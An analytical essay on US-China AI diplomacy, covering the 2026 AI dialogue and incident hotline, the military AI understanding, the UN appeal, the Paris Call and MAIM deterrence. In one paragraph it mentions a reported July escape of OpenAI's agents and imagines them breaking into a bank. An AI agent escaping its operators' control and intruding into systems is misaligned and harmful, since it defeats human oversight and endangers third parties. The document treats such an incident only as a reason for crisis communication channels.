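During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that the two leading AI powers needed to work together "to promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That wording puts development first and is not an offer to slow down.

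The American side proposed the incident hotline in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators took Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared losing the race. American officials are often just as suspicious of Chinese calls for cooperation.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list includes both in the seventh of its eight entries, but uses the term AI instead of SI.

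Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. The two countries' armed forces did agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Beijing analyst Wang Zichen saw such working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

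A hotline could matter in a case like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But a hotline only helps if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

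Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the hotline as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They do not restrain AI development or include verification or enforcement. Washington and Moscow set a hopeful precedent when they agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, weeks before they signed the test ban. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, and nothing AI has done so far has frightened leaders nearly as much.

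Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The contrast makes China look slightly more cooperative than it is, because a country that is behind has less to lose from a slowdown, and Xi did not offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

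The next day Bessent announced a further understanding, on military AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second rule is much looser, since it would allow a drone to choose a single target by itself as long as nobody called that major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding extends a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

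Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding, though it clearly affects other dealings between the two countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the improved relations. China would probably want those curbs relaxed in return for accepting a slowdown, but American officials regard them as their best means of staying ahead. In one possible bargain, the United States would sell China chips with monitoring devices, so that Beijing gained computing power and Washington could see how Chinese companies used it. Neither government has proposed this. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

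### The United Nations and the Paris Call

Four days after President Trump rejected global rules in Shenzhen, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is short for a treaty but not unreasonable, since the 1963 test ban took less than two weeks to negotiate once the powers had decided what to leave out. The harder problem is that Guterres cannot make either AI power take part.

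Smaller countries have tried to start cooperating without the United States and China. On November 9, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

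The Paris Call therefore cannot produce a mutual pause. France and China stayed out of the 1963 test ban, but it held among the others because those two were too far behind to threaten them. An AI agreement without the two leaders would leave out the powers most able to threaten its members. The Paris Call might still be useful for verification, because companies that let outsiders test their models under a voluntary scheme would find out which checks work and which leak their secrets.

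### Deterrence instead of agreement

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other through threats, without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

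Under MAIM, a state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the world. They want governments to make it safer by stating clearly what would provoke which response, and by building data centres away from cities. If they are right, a decisive lead is hard to win by racing, because rivals would sabotage the attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider "carefully crafted deterrence measures" a possible alternative to racing, though they put more weight on cooperation.

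A government would struggle to know when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance might look like any other large training run, or might come from a new algorithm running on old chips. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real would be only about 32% (0.045 out of 0.14). A government that attacked on every alarm would be striking a nuclear-armed rival over an ordinary project about two times in three.

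MAIM's supporters can reply that deterrence requires detecting only the largest projects, whereas a treaty requires detecting small violations as well. They can also say that an uncertain threat can still make a government cautious. Both points are fair, but the threat gives each side a reason to bury its data centres and scatter its chips, which would make later warnings even less reliable.

Under deterrence, governments therefore need much the same information as they would under an agreement, but they have worse means of getting it. If inspections reduced false alarms from 10% to 1%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 32% to about 83%. Even governments that never intend to pause have a reason to let inspectors in, because a rival has no cause to bomb a training run it can see is ordinary.
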